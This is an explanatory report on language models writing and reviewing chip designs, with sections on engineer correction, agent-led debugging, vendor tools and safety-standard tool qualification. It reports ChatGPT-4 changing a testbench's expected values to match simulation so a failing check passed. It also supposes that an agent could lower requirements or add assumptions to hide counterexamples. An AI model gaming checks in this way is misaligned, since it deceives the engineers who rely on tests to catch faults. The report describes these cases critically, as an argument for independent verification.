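Forty-two of the designs also had a version with an automatically planted fault, such as a swapped operator. On these designs, the 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews, but missed the planted one in only nine of 504. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault changes one visible detail, whereas a model's own mistake is in code generated to look right. A company that tests its reviewer only on planted faults will therefore probably overestimate it.

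The real bugs came from fairly weak models. Stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to see, but this test can't show that.

### Repeated votes and late reasoning

Asking the same model several times did not help. Mahmud took the majority vote of five answers from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 percentage points, because at least 93% of the modules got five identical votes. A model that misunderstands a Verilog rule usually misunderstands it every time. Combining three models from different companies worked better, but only matched the best single model.

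The order of the answer mattered more. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. In one case, Gemma 4 declared a module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded, too late to change the verdict, that it was faulty. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, the best reviewers' results changed little, but GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. It rejected 19% of correct modules, down from 59%, but missed 8.8% of bugs, up from 1.8%.

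### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Mahmud also checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct warnings. Two models classified each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and a person read every explanation labelled false. About 94% named the real defect. The models classified 50, or nearly 4%, as based on a nonexistent defect, and the person confirmed 48 of these. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to be useful.

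The strongest reviewers almost always gave the right reason for flagging a faulty module, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The models' stated confidence often did not help identify their mistakes. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and got about a fifth of them wrong.

Engineers do best to treat a model's warning as a claim to test. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier of two 4-bit numbers on the mistaken grounds that the circuit lost the upper bits of its intermediate results. Simulating 15 times 15 disproves this, because the circuit gives 225, whereas the error described would give 49. Teams can also have two different models review each design and then simulate the designs on which they disagree. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of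 those, but in one of the two shared mistakes, both approved a module with a bug.

A module can still be faulty when the model's reason for flagging it is wrong. One faulty module had an asynchronous reset where its specification required a synchronous one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged the module, but their explanations cited a legal SystemVerilog construct as the error and didn't mention the reset. An engineer who dismissed the warning because the construct was legal would have left the bug in the design.

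## How engineers correct generated designs

Automatic repair produces either a design that passes its checks or a list of failures, and a model's review produces an opinion. An engineer then has to decide what to do next. Depending on the problem, this requires someone who can read waveforms or someone who knows what the customer wants.

### From a failed test to sign-off

Suppose a model generates a new test for the four-word queue. The test writes the numbers 10 to 13, requests a read, waits one tick and compares `data_out` with 10. In simulation, `data_out` is 11.

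The engineer first has to work out whether the design, the test or the specification is wrong. The design always shows the oldest word on `data_out`, and a read removes it, so one tick after the request the output already shows the next word. The test assumes that the requested word arrives one tick after the request. Engineers build queues both ways, so the design and the test are both reasonable. The specification needs fixing, because it requires a read to remove the oldest word but doesn't define when the reader sees it. To settle the timing, the engineer asks whoever is building the block that reads from the queue.

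Other failures do come from the design, and the engineer has to find the faulty lines. Here is the unrepaired `queue4` under a test that compares only the words and ignores "full" and "empty". Letters stand for words, and each row shows the values after the tick:

| Tick | Request | Count | Words held | `data_out` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write A | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | write B and read | 0 | 1 | B |
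| 3 | write C | 1 | 2 | B |
| 4 | write D | 2 | 3 | B |
| 5 | write E | 3 | 4 | B |
| 6 | write F | 4 | 4, but B is lost | F |

The test first fails after tick 6, when the output should still be B. The engineer works backwards from there. F replaced B because the queue accepted a write while it held four words, and it accepted the write because the count was only 3. The count stopped matching the number of words at tick 2, when a read and a write arrived together, so the engineer suspects the two lines that change the count.

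*CorrectHDL* (2025) points out that engineers often correct generated designs without a bit-accurate reference. They have to interpret the specification, study the waveforms and infer what each signal should have been, which can take up some of the time that generation saved.

Once the engineer knows the cause, they can edit the two lines or tell the model what to change. Editing is quicker for a fix this small, but a message may be better if several files have to change together. If the engineer writes only "the queue loses words," the model has to search for the cause again. It can skip that search if the message includes the rule, "a write and a read at the same tick must leave the count unchanged."

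Some reported bugs need no fix. The two-bit write pointer returns to 0 after 3, as intended, so the code can add 1 to it without checking for the end. A model's review might still include a warning that the pointer runs past the last slot. The engineer can confirm that the pointer wraps correctly by passing five words through the queue one at a time, then dismiss the warning.

Sign-off comes last. Wang proposes that teams write down in advance what they will accept, as a contract with five parts:

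Γ = (R, A, P, M, U)

R contains the requirements, such as that the queue never loses a word. A contains assumptions about the surroundings, P the physical constraints such as the clock rate, M the checks that the design must pass, and U the rules about who may approve it. Before approving the queue, the engineer must confirm that each result is of the kind specified in M and applies to the current version. Even a genuine proof about the unrepaired `queue4` doesn't cover the repaired one.

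### Why a patch may not last

A patch to a generated file corrects only that file. If a colleague later has a model write an eight-slot queue from the same specification, the new queue may miscount just as the old one did. The patch can also be lost if a model rewrites the patched file to fix something else.

To prevent this, the engineer can add a sentence to the specification: "A write and a read that the queue accepts at the same tick leave the number of words unchanged." The engineer can also add the earlier assertion about simultaneous requests to the project's checks. The sentence makes the mistake less likely, and the assertion catches it if it happens anyway. The assertion doesn't depend on the number of slots, so it also works for the larger queue if that queue keeps a count.

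A wrong correction in the specification or the tests lasts as long as a right one. Wang therefore treats a change to a test as a change to the specification that needs its own review. Without that review, an agent could lower a clock rate requirement it can't meet, or add assumptions that exclude every counterexample to a rule it can't satisfy.

Wang also wants teams to record which results depend on which files. When a file changes, every result that depends on it, directly or through other files, counts as out of date until someone reruns the check or shows that the change doesn't affect the result. Expanding the queue from four slots to eight would make its proofs out of date, along with those of any block that relied on its size, but wouldn't affect the proofs of an unrelated multiplier. The method fails if people forget to record a dependency. Wang illustrates it with a synthetic example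 and has no measurements from real projects.

### Chip-Chat

*Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023) is an early detailed record of an engineer correcting a model's hardware code. An experienced hardware engineer, who was one of the researchers, worked with ChatGPT-4 to design a small 8-bit processor. The model wrote all of the processor's Verilog and most of its specification. The engineer steered the conversation, checked the output, and wrote only the outer file that connects the processor to the chip's pins.

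This took 125 messages from the engineer, who also discarded an answer and asked for a new one 65 times. Of these restarts, 57 came in the first eight topics and only eight in the remaining eleven, as the engineer became more experienced with the model. The most difficult request, for the connections of the control unit, took ten restarts. The answer the engineer finally accepted still lacked some inputs and outputs, which were added in later messages.

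Bug fixing took 19 of the messages, five of which dealt with a mistake in the specification. The processor's forward branches skipped two instructions, and during simulation the team realised this didn't leave enough room for a longer jump. The engineer had the specification changed to skip three instructions, then had the model update the control unit and datapath to match.

ChatGPT-4 repeatedly failed to write plausible tests, so Blocklove and colleagues supplied test programs covering all 24 instructions and ran them in simulation and on an FPGA. They then sent the processor for manufacture. They present the project as a proof of concept. Because it involved only one engineer and one design, it can't show whether this method is faster than writing the code by hand.

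### Grading the help

The same group then measured how much help a model needs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Hardware Design and Test*, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT to write eight student-level circuits and a testbench for each, repeating each task three times. At first the model received only the tools' error messages. If the same kind of error appeared three times, the engineer named the type of problem. If that didn't help, the engineer identified the specific error. If the model still couldn't fix it, the engineer explained where the error was and how to fix it. A conversation counted as a failure if this last step didn't work, if the engineer had to write Verilog, or if the conversation went past 25 messages.

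| Most help given | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Error messages from tools | 9 | 2 |
| Type of problem | 8 | 4 |
| Specific error | 0 | 2 |
| Exact place and remedy | 4 | 0 |
| Failed | 2 | 14 |

ChatGPT-4 produced designs that passed its own tests in 10 of 24 conversations without human help, and in another 12 with help. Two of those 12 designs, both electronic dice, were still wrong. One rolled a 2 and then only 1s. Blocklove and colleagues found the two faulty designs by checking every passing design by hand.

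Most of the repairs were to the tests, because the circuits usually needed little or no change. In one of these repairs, ChatGPT-4 removed a failure without fixing anything. A shift register had to take in a 1 at each of eight clock ticks, so it should have ended up holding 11111111. The model's test expected 10000000, and the simulation gave 01111111, probably because the test read the register just before the eighth shift took effect. After receiving the error messages, ChatGPT-4 changed the expected values in this check and the other two failing checks to match the simulation, and the test passed.

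The register did meet its specification, but the revised test didn't show that, because any design passes a test that uses the design's own outputs as the expected results. An engineer reading the change might have asked why eight 1s had become seven. Blocklove and colleagues counted this conversation among the nine that needed only error messages.

They had the circuits from one set of ChatGPT-4 conversations manufactured. Each behaved on the chip as it had in simulation, including the dice that kept rolling 1s, so this confirmed that the simulations were accurate but not that the designs were correct.

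Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the counts are a poor guide to what current models need.

### Agents take over the debugging

After these experiments, researchers tried to do without the engineer, according to *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025). One reason is that expert supervision of the model makes the process more expensive and may slow it down, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Paradigm-Based Automatic HDL Code Generation Using LLMs*.

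Agents can now do much of the waveform analysis. Krishna and colleagues' agent investigated why its processor carried out an extra instruction after a jump. The agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table and looked for the first register write that differed from the expected one.

The agent's only instructions from a user were in the short requirements document, although it also had the manuals for the instruction set. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes how a newer version built an AI accelerator in 80 hours, acknowledges the point made by some in the industry that open-source processors in the training data may have made the earlier task easier.

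In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) counted the human messages in a project where agents developed a simple processor into one that can handle three instructions at once and run them out of order. A person set the goals, proposed directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, and the agents did the detailed design, coding, testing and analysis.

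The records for three changes in the final processor include 11 messages from the person, 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and four runs on the FPGA board, though Itoh and Kadomoto note that the records are incomplete. The agents produced 29 candidate designs along the way. The message count isn't directly comparable with Chip-Chat's 125, which covered a whole processor. People's role had also changed, from describing individual bugs to setting goals and approving results.

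The agents also found a problem that a person reading the code would probably have missed. One change made the processor faster in a test of ten rounds but 10% slower over 8,000 rounds. The agents discovered the slowdown on the FPGA and rejected the change. They then traced it to a predictor that sets how long certain instructions wait. Once the predictor had predicted the longest wait, the events that would have corrected it no longer occurred. The processor's results were correct throughout, so checking only those would not have revealed the problem.

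People still do more of the debugging in some projects. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) used agents to design two small processors, each of which took about a million tokens. Engineers guided the agents, mainly during debugging and synthesis.

Less evidence comes from manufactured chips. Krishna and colleagues stopped at a layout. Itoh and Kadomoto used an FPGA, and they cite ChatCPU, a 2024 system whose developers reported sending a processor for manufacture. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) mentions the "successful fabrication" of a pulse generator from model-written code, but the two tools it names for this only simulate circuits and display their signals.

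### Engineers at a chip company

In most of these projects, researchers tested their own systems. For *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 17 engineers at a large chip company, evidently their own employer, Intel. Ten were hardware engineers, and all were heavy users of the company's internal chat tools.

The engineers most often dealt with bad output by splitting the work into small pieces. One hardware engineer found that the tool did well with 10 to 20 lines, but could start "going off the rails" when asked for a single change in 100 lines. Another pasted in one small function at a time to test each answer. Engineers also refined their requests over several rounds, supplied more context, inspected the output by eye, or started again.

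Moss and colleagues had expected accuracy to be the main concern. Seven engineers commented on it, but none considered errors a reason to avoid the tools. They trusted the company's existing code reviews and tests to catch mistakes. They had more trouble with overly generic answers and with tools that misread tables and documents.

The interviewees' confidence seems reasonable for 20 lines of code that an engineer has read and that the usual tests will run, but less so for whole processors written by agents. They mostly saw generating large amounts of code as a bad use of the tools, because it would undermine the checks they relied on. The study also selected frequent users, who may be happier with the tools than their colleagues, and it did not measure how many errors they missed.

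No controlled trial appears to have compared hardware engineers doing the same work with and without a language model. Wang cites a randomised study in which experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. That study covered software projects and older tools, so it is weak evidence about chip design today. But it is a good reason to measure how long it takes to reach a design that an engineer accepts, not just a first version.

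### How human-led projects do

Human-led projects set a low standard. Siemens EDA's 2026 survey found a first-silicon success rate of 5%. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives the company's earlier figures as 32% for 2020, 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024. The survey changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so only the drop from 14% to 5% compares similar samples. Most projects in 2026 were also behind schedule, and more bugs were reaching production in FPGA designs.

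The survey now reflects work done partly with AI. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. "AI" here includes older machine-learning methods as well as language models. Debugging and generating tests were among the main uses. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, the available data, and trust or explainability. These results don't show whether AI has made first-silicon success more or less likely.

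Checking takes up much of engineers' time. Zheng and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of the survey, in which teams at their peak averaged just over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, and the designers spent about half their time on verification. A team that matched these averages would have the equivalent of about 20 of its 26 engineers working on checking. SemiWiki reports from an earlier edition that debugging took 47% of verification time.

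The time spent on verification limits how much time companies can save by generating code faster. If verification takes half of a project's time and doesn't overlap with the other work, making that other work instantaneous would only halve the project's length.

### What Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell

The three large suppliers of chip-design software now sell AI systems that mostly leave the final check to existing tools. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes assistants from Cadence and Synopsys that read design documents and verification data, help with debugging, and draft assertions, parts of testbenches, and scripts. Conventional simulators and formal tools then run what the assistants have written. In early deployments, people review the results and sign off on them.

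Siemens has added agents to Questa One, its verification software, to help plan checks, run them and debug failures. In I-Connect007's *Siemens Accelerates Integrated Circuit Design and Verification with Agentic AI*, the company says customers can set how much human oversight applies to critical decisions.

The published speed-up figures come from the vendors. Cadence reports that its ChipStack product raises productivity in selected tasks, and Synopsys reports reaching validated RTL up to 50 times faster in a selected workflow. Wang warns against comparing these figures or multiplying them together, because the vendors measured different tasks against different baselines. A whole project may also speed up far less than a single stage. If the stage that Synopsys speeds up took a fifth of a project's time, a 50-fold gain would save just under 20% of the total.

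In *Prompt. Verify. Repeat*, Hassan, Nadeem and colleagues recommend a repair loop with a similar division of labour. The model writes assertions, tests and bug fixes, and both people and established tools check them. They warn that a wrong assertion can pass even when the design is faulty, creating a false sense of security.

### How reliable is human correction?

Models can easily generate more designs than engineers have time to review. The 29 candidate designs in Itoh and Kadomoto's records led to only three adopted changes, and automated tests did most of the sorting. Wang points out that generating more candidates can reduce the number of accepted changes if engineers and tools spend their time on weak ones. Reading also catches only some errors. At Intel, people reading the Pentium 4's code found about a fifth of the bugs recorded before tape-out.

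Generated code can look convincing and still be wrong, as with the miscount in `queue4`. *EstRTL* (2026) describes a test of four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, on 156 short problems. On average, 49% of the errors were obvious and very unlikely to be made by a human engineer, and the most common errors involved only one or two lines. A careful reader should catch many of these, but an experienced reviewer may instead be looking for the mistakes that colleagues usually make.

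People also tend to check a machine less carefully once it has been right many times, which psychologists call automation bias, and this can cancel out the benefit of a better model. In an invented example, a model gets 20 of 100 designs wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, so four get through. A newer model gets only ten wrong, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only half, so five get through. How strong the effect is among hardware engineers is still an open question. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (2026), a survey of people who work on requirements, though not specifically for hardware, lists over-reliance and hallucinations as reasons for careful review.

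Teams can counter this by planting known faults, including mistakes models have made, in the designs engineers review and counting how many the engineers catch.

Engineers may also understand a design less well if they didn't write it. For example, an engineer who receives a finished queue module may never think about what happens to the count when a read and a write arrive together, which they would have had to decide if they had written the module by hand. Moss and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that programmers and other office workers can lose skills by relying too heavily on AI tools, but their interviews did not measure this.

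Beginners can already produce designs that they might struggle to correct. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026) describes a session in which 18 high-school students with no previous experience used a chat agent to design chips that generate video signals. All eight groups had a design ready for manufacture within 90 minutes. This makes chip design far more accessible, and mistakes in a video pattern are harmless, but completing the steps up to manufacture no longer shows that the designer understands the circuit.

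*Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (2025) suggests having models explain failures in plain language and leaving the fix to the engineer, who remains responsible for the design and may learn from the explanation. This is slower than letting an agent make the repair, so companies may prefer to use it for the parts of a chip where a mistake would cost the most.

### Checking only a contract

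Supporters of formal methods argue that proofs address many of these worries. If a tool proves that the code satisfies a formal contract, engineers need to read only the contract, and they don't have to trust the model for anything the proof covers.

This works best when the contract is much shorter than the design. For a circuit that divides a positive whole number n by another, d, the core of the contract fits on one line:

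n = q × d + r, with 0 ≤ r < d

A division has only one correct quotient and remainder, however the circuit computes them. An engineer can check the line of the contract that defines them in a minute, while the code for a fast divider may run to hundreds of lines. The contract also needs rules for when the answer appears and for division by zero.

The saving is smaller for the queue. Its contract has to cover resets, both outputs, the order of the words, refused requests, and reads and writes at the same tick. As assertions, these rules could be nearly as long as the code, which is only about 35 lines. The same may be true of controllers with many special cases. No published experiment seems to have compared how many mistakes engineers find in contracts and in code. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same misunderstandings in both, then giving the contracts to one group of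 engineers and the code to another.

A contract for one block also leaves out the block's interactions with software and power management, so an engineer who reads only the contract has no reason to think of them. Siemens EDA notes that teams may never write these interactions down.

The queue's reset is an example. The specification requires the queue to be empty after a reset, and a tool can prove that the count goes to 0 and "empty" turns on. But the reset doesn't erase the four slots, so `data_out` still shows whatever word is in the first one. This is harmless if the queue carries text to a serial port, but if it carries encryption keys, part of an old key may remain visible to the next user of the circuit. The contract would then need another rule, which an engineer would think to add only after finding out what the queue is for.

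## Using generated designs in safety-relevant chips

Chips control the brakes in cars and the control surfaces of aircraft, and they stop factory machines when someone steps too close. A company that sells a chip for such a use normally has to show that its engineers followed a safety standard. The main standards are older than today's language models, but engineers can apply their rules for design tools that introduce errors to a model that writes Verilog.

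### Faults that every copy shares

A random failure, such as a worn-out connection or a stored bit flipped by radiation, affects one chip while thousands of others with the same design keep working. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the design, the manufacturing process or the documentation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of a report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Eliminating it requires changing the design or whatever else caused it.

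A language model's mistakes in a chip design are systematic faults, even when they began with a random choice of token, because every chip made from the design will contain them. If a company manufactures the unrepaired `queue4`, every chip will miscount on the same sequences of requests.

Engineers protect against random failures with redundancy. Suppose a brake system has two identical controllers, and a separate circuit switches to a safe mode if their outputs differ. If each controller has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

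10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

This calculation does not help if both controllers contain the faulty queue. They receive the same commands, miscount at the same clock tick and later drop the same command. Their outputs still match, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. With three identical controllers and a majority vote, all three would produce the same wrong output and the vote would accept it.

Engineers can catch mistakes in a design by comparing it with a different design for the same job. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes how ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, lets engineers split a strict requirement into less strict ones for redundant parts, provided the parts are diverse and independent. Two designs from one language model are poor candidates for this, because the model may misread the specification the same way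 both times.

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random failures. At its strictest level, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. The standard sets no such target for design mistakes, because engineers cannot credibly measure so low a rate before a chip is in use. Instead, engineers must follow a prescribed process of reviews, tests and records.

Language models can also help with random failures. *FT-Pilot* (2026) uses them to rewrite RTL so that it tolerates faults, and *SafeGen* (2026) uses them to write assertions for functional safety. But protective circuits need the same checks as the rest of the design, because a mistake in one is another systematic fault.

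### What three standards require of tools

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Part 8 of the standard covers supporting processes, including "confidence in the use of software tools" (ISO, 2018). Part 11 covers semiconductors, but ISO (2018) describes it as purely informative, meaning that it suggests ways to interpret the other parts and adds no requirements.

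The basic standard for aircraft hardware is DO-254, which dates from 2000 and is called ED-80 in Europe. EASA clarified it for Europe in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), and the FAA did the same for the United States in *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). Both documents describe one acceptable way to show that hardware complies with the law, but companies may propose another. Each piece of hardware has a design assurance level, and level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

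A company has to identify what each tool does and whether anyone will independently assess its output. According to the FAA, this assessment should cover all the errors that the tool could introduce into the design or fail to detect. A company that can show this coverage doesn't have to qualify the tool. Otherwise, it may have to qualify a tool that helps design hardware at levels A to C or verify hardware at levels A or B.

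IEC 61508 is a general standard for industrial safety systems, and ISO 26262 grew out of it. Part 3, which covers software, sets requirements for support tools and sorts them into three classes (IEC, 2010). T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the program. T2 tools, such as test software, can miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program. By analogy, a model that writes RTL belongs in T3, while one that only writes tests belongs in T2.

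### Classifying a generator under ISO 26262

The rules for cars make a good worked example, because the classification depends on only two judgements. Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a guide on the website of the chip company Analog Devices, sets them out. Tool impact (TI) is about whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related design or fail to detect one. It is TI1 if engineers can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) is the degree of confidence that something will prevent or catch the tool's errors. Together they determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

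| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, but a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 does.

If a language model writes the four-word queue for an ASIL D brake controller, the model's tool impact is TI2 because it could write the version that miscounts. The rest of its classification depends on what happens to the code afterwards.

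In a light review, an engineer reads the 35 lines and runs a model-generated test of four writes followed by four reads, which the faulty queue passes. The engineer might notice the two conflicting lines, but the company has no good reason to count on it. That makes the detection level TD3 and the confidence level TCL3, so the company would have to qualify the model.

With full independent checking, a second engineer reviews the requirements and writes assertions from them without looking at the code, including one for a read and a write in the same clock cycle. A qualified formal tool proves the assertions for every reachable state and confirms that their triggers can occur. The team plants faults to see whether the assertions catch them, then tests the queue together with the blocks around it. With these checks in place, the company can argue for TD1, which results in TCL1, so the model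 needs no qualification.

The model and its code are the same in both cases. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that the level depends on how a project uses the tool.

The table doesn't include the model's accuracy. A model that gets one design in ten wrong and a model that gets one in a million wrong are both TI2, and neither error rate affects how reliably later steps find an error. Companies therefore don't have to defend an error rate that they can't demonstrate, and using a better model doesn't justify weaker checks.

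The formal tool in the second workflow needs a classification too. It could report a proof that doesn't exist, as Tran's checker did. If no later step would catch that error, the tool needs qualification. Siemens, which sells chip-design tools, notes that many uses of such tools are TI2.

Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* warns that a TCL1 result is no "free pass", because safety may then depend on the user catching every error the tool makes. The consultancy LHP advises companies to work through the evaluation for an AI workflow before assuming the result will be TCL1. The standard doesn't attach a number to "high confidence", so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same workflow.

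### Why qualifying the model is hard

Iskande lists four ways to qualify a tool under ISO 26262, and all four are difficult for a language model.

A company can cite a record of successful use for the same purpose under similar conditions. But AI companies replace their models often, and an old model's record is weak evidence about its successor. A different prompt or an unfamiliar type of circuit could also make the record irrelevant. The FAA does not accept an aircraft design tool's history as sufficient on its own.

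Two other methods look at how the supplier built the tool. The company can evaluate the supplier's development process or show that the supplier followed a safety standard. The developers of a compiler can link each of its functions to a requirement and to the code that carries it out. But a language model's behaviour comes mostly from training, and its developers can't identify the part that makes it count the words in a queue correctly.

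The report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards apply fully to Class I and partly to Class II, where additional methods cover the rest. No adequate methods are known for Class III. The report says deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III. If a language model belongs in Class III, the report gives no acceptable way to use it in developing a safety function.

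The remaining method is validation, in which engineers test the tool to show that its errors either don't occur or will be detected. Slides by the certification company UL (2024) describe this as testing against requirements that specify the tool's behaviour. For a synthesis program, engineers can list the Verilog constructs it must translate and test each one, but they can't list every specification that someone could write in English for a language model. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 correct designs in a row would show only that the error rate is probably below one in a thousand for specifications like those tested.

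A company can at least stop the model from changing by downloading one with open weights and keeping that exact file. If it also sets the temperature to zero, repeating a test should give the same answer. The company can then validate this setup, but it still wouldn't have a list of the ways the model can fail, and it would have to repeat the validation whenever it wanted a newer model.

Qualifying the fixed software around a model is more realistic than qualifying the model itself. In Li and colleagues' refinement system, the engine, the prover and the translator to Verilog follow definite rules, so engineers can test them as they would test a compiler. The model could change every month without affecting the qualification of these tools.

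### The model as an untrusted author

Safety standards don't require a company to prove that its engineers never make mistakes. Other people check the engineers' work. A company can treat a language model the same way, relying on the checks and making no claim about the model.

Aviation already has rules for designs of uncertain quality. Companies often buy ready-made blocks and use them in their own chips. The FAA warns that the rigour of the supplier's design and verification may be unknown, that documentation may be missing, and that the buyer may not understand how the block works. If the supplier's information falls short, the buyer has to do additional work. The buyer also has to plan how to verify the block itself, the block after synthesis and layout, and its connections to the rest of the chip.

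These rules don't strictly apply to generated code, because they cover commercial products with many users. Generated code is in some respects the harder case, because a purchased block may come with a list of known errors and years of use in other products, while a newly generated module has neither. Still, the three-part verification plan would suit it well.

Requirements also have to be more thorough when the design comes from an untrusted author. For hardware at levels A and B, the FAA expects companies to define unusual and boundary conditions as requirements, along with what the design should do in each. For example, a read and a write might reach a full queue at the same tick. The company would have to decide whether the queue accepts the new word before anyone could call the code correct. Someone who didn't write the requirements also has to validate them.

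Engineers must then connect each requirement to the code and to a check. Safety engineers call this traceability. For the repaired queue, part of the record might look like this:

| Requirement | Code | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The queue is empty after a reset | The three lines under `if (reset)` | Assertion about the count and "empty" |
| Words come out unchanged and in order | The memory and both pointers | Proof that follows one word through the queue |
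| A full queue refuses a write, even during a read | The condition `write && !full` | Assertion about simultaneous requests |
| None | An extra output that shows the stored words | None |

The last row is an invented example of an output that a model might add because similar designs in its training data had one. It could be useful for debugging, and it wouldn't cause tests of the other requirements to fail. But nobody asked for it, and it might expose data that should stay inside the chip. An engineer who traces only from requirements to code will miss it, so engineers also have to trace from the code back to the requirements.

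Keeping such records by hand takes a lot of work. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes that language models draft them, along with tables of how each part could fail and whether the chip would detect the failure. A model working alone could invent facts, a risk the paper considers unacceptable for certification evidence. The proposed system therefore ties the drafts to a database that links each requirement to its implementation, verification, evidence and the relevant clause of the standard.

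Code coverage can't replace any of this. The FAA recognises it as a way to find parts of a design that the tests never exercised, but not as a measure of whether the tests cover the requirements.

A company might prefer to begin with devices that the FAA classes as simple, meaning that tests and analyses can verify them completely under all foreseeable conditions. Devices with few functions, few state machines and a single clock are more likely to qualify. Simple devices need less paperwork, and full verification catches nearly all of a generator's mistakes. Combining simple parts doesn't necessarily produce a simple device, so a company can't avoid the stricter rules by generating a large chip one small module at a time.

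### When a model also writes the checks

If a model writes the tests, a mistake in them can hide a fault in the design, so writing tests is also a TI2 use under ISO 26262. The FAA counts a tool as a verification tool if it generates test cases and uses coverage to determine when the requirements have been fully verified.

The bigger effect is on the generator's classification. In the worked example, the company could argue for TD1 because a second engineer had written the assertions from the requirements. If the model that wrote the queue also writes the assertions, misreading one sentence can cause errors in both, and even a qualified formal tool will then prove the wrong rule. Unless the company has another independent check, the classification probably returns to TD3.

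Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 1,000 modules and gets 100 of them wrong. Engineers find 80 of the faulty modules by reading the code, and independent tests catch 95% of the remaining 20, so one gets through. If five of those 20 come from misreadings that are also built into the tests, however, the tests miss all five and about one of the other 15, so about six get through.

A second model from another company may share some of these misreadings. So an engineer has to review the rules unless the project has an outside reference, such as an existing simulator. The FAA expects a review of every verification case anyway, to confirm that each case suits its requirement and that the cases cover all the requirements. That review takes much longer when a model writes thousands of tests in an hour.

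Engineers can still freely use model-written tests in addition to the required checks. These tests may find a fault that the required checks missed, and they do no harm if they find nothing. They become dangerous when a company counts them as evidence or drops some of its own checks because of them.

### AI in the vehicle and AI in the design office

When a language model writes part of a car's brake controller, the tool rules in part 8 of ISO 26262 apply. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, does not apply, because it covers AI that runs inside a vehicle, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework for arguing that such systems are safe. If a chip runs a neural network and a language model wrote the chip's RTL, engineers need both standards.

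The report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted makes the same distinction. Its usage levels A1 and A2 are for AI within a safety-related system, and B1 and B2 are for AI used only during development. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by a German commission on occupational safety standards, notes that the report treats use in development as less critical. This makes sense when people and tools check the AI's work, but an unchecked development mistake ends up in every chip and may be as dangerous as a mistake by AI within the system.

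More specific guidance is being drafted. The planned ISO/IEC 22440 series is to include the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The drafts are well advanced, and in April 2026 ISO/IEC closed a round of voting and comments on the part with worked examples.

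The older standards are also changing. Analog Devices' *Desirable properties of software* gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. The new edition makes the requirements for tools more explicit and adds guidance on FPGAs and systems-on-chip, according to the software company Gofore (2025). According to a note to Iskande's guide, the new edition's drafters also want to make it clearer that a company may check a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. That would give engineers a firmer basis for using the untrusted-author approach in industrial systems.

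The updated standard for cars will take longer, with the third edition of ISO 26262 planned for the second quarter of 2028, according to Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026). The update lists five gaps for the committees to address. The one about machine learning covers training data and neural networks that drift, and none of the five covers models that write designs.

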